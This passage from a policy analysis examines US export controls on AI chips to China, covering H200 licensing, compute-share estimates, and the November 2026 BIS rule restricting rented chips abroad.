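Dean Ball accepts much of Heim's reasoning but thinks it undermines the case for the limits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that leading supporters of export limits no longer claim that they will stop China from building frontier models. They say the aim is to deny China an ecosystem, meaning the economic benefits of using AI everywhere. Ball calls this sensible. But he argues that if frontier AI is also a weapon that an adversary wants to use against the West, one good model may be all it needs, and the limits are unlikely to keep it from getting one.

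The number of chips needed to run AI agents supports his argument. Based on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, one H200 running DeepSeek's R1 could run about seven agents at 59 tokens a second each. Ten thousand hacking agents would need roughly 1,400 H200s, or 0.04% of China's frontier-usable stock. A bigger model would need more, perhaps many times more, but the total would still be trivial for a state, so a chip shortage that forces a chatbot company to ration free users wouldn't constrain an intelligence service.

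Model quality is a better reply to Ball than quantity. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in the British and American governments' hacking tests. If a model that can exploit software flaws arrives months later, defenders have time to fix those flaws first. This supports the chip limits only if they cause the delay and defenders use the time, and neither is certain.

Ball also objects that restricting a physical good people want creates smuggling and semi-legal workarounds, and that each workaround calls for a new rule. Washington began in 2022 with a narrow list of products, and within about two years it was proposing to regulate chip exports, large data centres and the use of frontier models in nearly every country. The 2026 rule on rented chips, which came after he wrote this, fits the pattern.

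### Do limits speed up China's own chips?

Ball also argues that the limits pushed China to invest much more in its own chip industry, and that American limits will stop working once that industry is established. He considers that outcome inevitable. President Trump used a version of this argument in December 2025 when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government collecting a 25% fee. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), he said the sales would keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

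Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that China has many of the world's best AI researchers and that the United States should want them working on American technology.

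Opponents questioned how much China's industry had achieved. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei's apparent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would be a step backwards. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* summarizes his letter. He had a good case, because RAND estimates that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for roughly 1 million H100e, and Huawei's Ascend 950, which relies much more on Chinese factories, is slower than the 910C.

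The Institute for Progress objected on different grounds in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It argued that Chinese factories couldn't meet demand, so American chips would add to China's total without displacing Chinese-made ones. It expected Beijing to protect its chipmakers' sales with purchasing mandates whatever Washington did.

China has also discouraged its companies from using American chips. In 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, but China told its companies not to use it. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese regulators then considered requiring firms to buy domestic accelerators as a condition of importing the H200. By May 2026, about ten companies had American licences to buy the H200, but none had received any. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including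 ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* attributes this to Beijing, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was protecting its own industry.

This is fairly strong evidence against Trump's version of the argument, since an offer of better chips did not persuade China to stop developing its own. It is weaker evidence against Ball's, because three years of restrictions may have created the policy Beijing was defending, and a late offer couldn't undo that. So far, the limits have raised China's ambitions more than its output. Separate American limits on memory and chipmaking machines hold Huawei back, and extra demand can't do much to raise output at a factory that already sells everything it makes.

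### What the H200 could have changed

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and better memory, so it is useful for both training and serving. IFP compared its price-performance with that of the B300, the best Blackwell chip. For 8-bit training, the H200 delivers about 70% as much arithmetic per dollar, so a Chinese laboratory could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one by spending about 50% more. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so they cost nearly the same to use for much serving work, although the B300 is up to five times better on the workloads that suit it most.

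These results depend on the number format. A Blackwell chip can do three times as much arithmetic in 4-bit as in 8-bit, while the H200 has no 4-bit mode. If developers learn to train in 4-bit, an H200 cluster offers only about 20% of a B300 cluster's arithmetic per dollar, and the H200 becomes mainly useful for serving models.

IFP then estimated how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 (in IFP's summary) or 1.3 (in its main text) and 6.7 times as much. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy or how soon American firms would move to 4-bit number formats.

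The January 2026 rule capped chip shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Sellers also had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs that companies had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

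The approved chips would have added at least 15% to 20% to what Chinese firms can use if they had all arrived, and the full 3.4 million would have added more than half. The first real deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips and that Beijing wanted most of them kept in Hong Kong. Running 100,000 chips takes about 125 megawatts. Nvidia was reportedly holding another 500,000 chips built mainly for Chinese customers, which would need 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts that all of Hong Kong's data centres have together.

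Chinese policy had much of the effect of American export limits. A single cluster of 100,000 H200s in mainland China could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, roughly 60% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Harithas worries about this concentration of chips, which the Chinese government prevented to keep a market for its own chipmakers.

Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 2% of what Chinese firms can use. Nvidia then stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. IFP's near-parity scenario did not come close to happening, mostly for reasons outside its model.

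### The rule on rented chips

Chinese customers could avoid the export limits by renting chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that they had reserved much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on five- to seven-year contracts, which it described as perfectly legal under American law at the time.

BIS, the American export-control office, released a rule to close that route on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is the measure that the abandoned Diffusion Framework used for its country caps. An H100 has 15,832 units, so the threshold is

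12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Sites that share work over a network count as one. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

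A threshold this low restricts both training and serving. In 100 days, 758 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for training Kimi K3. That many chips is also 42% of the number that ran DeepSeek's entire service in February 2025. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, so a developer can't avoid it by hiring a foreign firm to do the training.

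Losing rented chips would probably hurt frontier training more than the wider industry, because those chips are in bigger clusters than domestic ones and make up a third of China's frontier-usable compute. The three Johor sites appear to be more than twice as large on average as China's largest known domestic ones. Without them, the national total would fall modestly, but the largest cluster open to a Chinese developer would shrink by more than half. Harithas's measure captures this effect better than Heim's.

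As an alternative to renting, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, but BIS returned the applications without action. Half of those chips at one site could have done about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Spread across several sites, the chips could have served customers throughout the region. The decision therefore affects both frontier training and the wider industry, and it may matter more than the loss of all the H200s that Washington licensed for China but Beijing turned away.

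### How long a delay

ChinaTalk modelled how many months later Chinese firms would reach a given amount of frontier-usable compute because of the rental rule. For each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay grows by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The headline estimate of six months therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

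This seems to conflict with the lag formula, by which the loss of every rented chip sets China back only about two months. The two figures measure different things. Effective compute at the frontier grows about 12-fold a year once better methods are included, so models recover quickly from the loss of a third of the chips. A chip stock grows much more slowly. If China's doubles every year, replacing a lost third takes

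12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 7 months

A six-month lag in compute may therefore put the best models only a couple of months behind in quality. ChinaTalk also expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in compute, because followers can copy, distil or steal what leaders have made. Those shortcuts don't reduce the number of chips needed to serve models to users.

The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. One reason for the uncertainty is that the rule exempts chips used exclusively in commercial recommendation systems, which rank, filter or suggest content without generating any. The main customer of the two biggest Johor sites appears to be ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. Meta's recommendation systems use up to about a million H100e, so ByteDance could plausibly claim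 the exemption for several hundred thousand chips. BIS would then have to check that those chips weren't used for other work at night.

The rule's text also doesn't cover Chinese firms that rent chips in US data centres, because those chips have never left the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this gap. Intermediaries can hide the real customer too. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that prosecutors are investigating, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

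| Decision | Affects training or serving | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China (2025) | Mainly serving | Washington allowed them for a fee, Beijing discouraged buyers |
| H200 sales to China (December 2025) | Both | 879,000 chips licensed, including AMD's; roughly 100,000 H200s shipped before Nvidia stopped |
| 1.12 million H200s for Chinese firms' sites in South-East Asia | Both | BIS returned the applications |
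| Limit on rented chips (November 2026) | Both, large training clusters most | In force, with 90 days for existing providers to get licences |
| Exemption for recommendation systems | Neither, if BIS polices it | In force |

The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to certify for themselves that a chip designed by a Chinese company needs no licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. The effect on training or serving depends on which chips BIS later allows, and ChinaTalk didn't try to model it.

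### Whether the rule will hold

BIS claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023 and that the new rule only makes this explicit. Lawyers are sceptical. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that it had lobbied for a law that would let it regulate this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements contestable. Data-centre owners with several years left on a Chinese contract have good reason to challenge those claims.

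The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026), but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Commerce will review licences case by case, and BIS has published no criteria for its decisions. ChinaTalk also questions whether the rule will be enforced because, a week after it appeared, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Huang, who had resigned as chief executive.

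Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), dated 1 December, describes no changes to the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing providers need their licences. If BIS grants most of these licences, Chinese developers will keep their best training clusters and the six-month estimate will be much too high.
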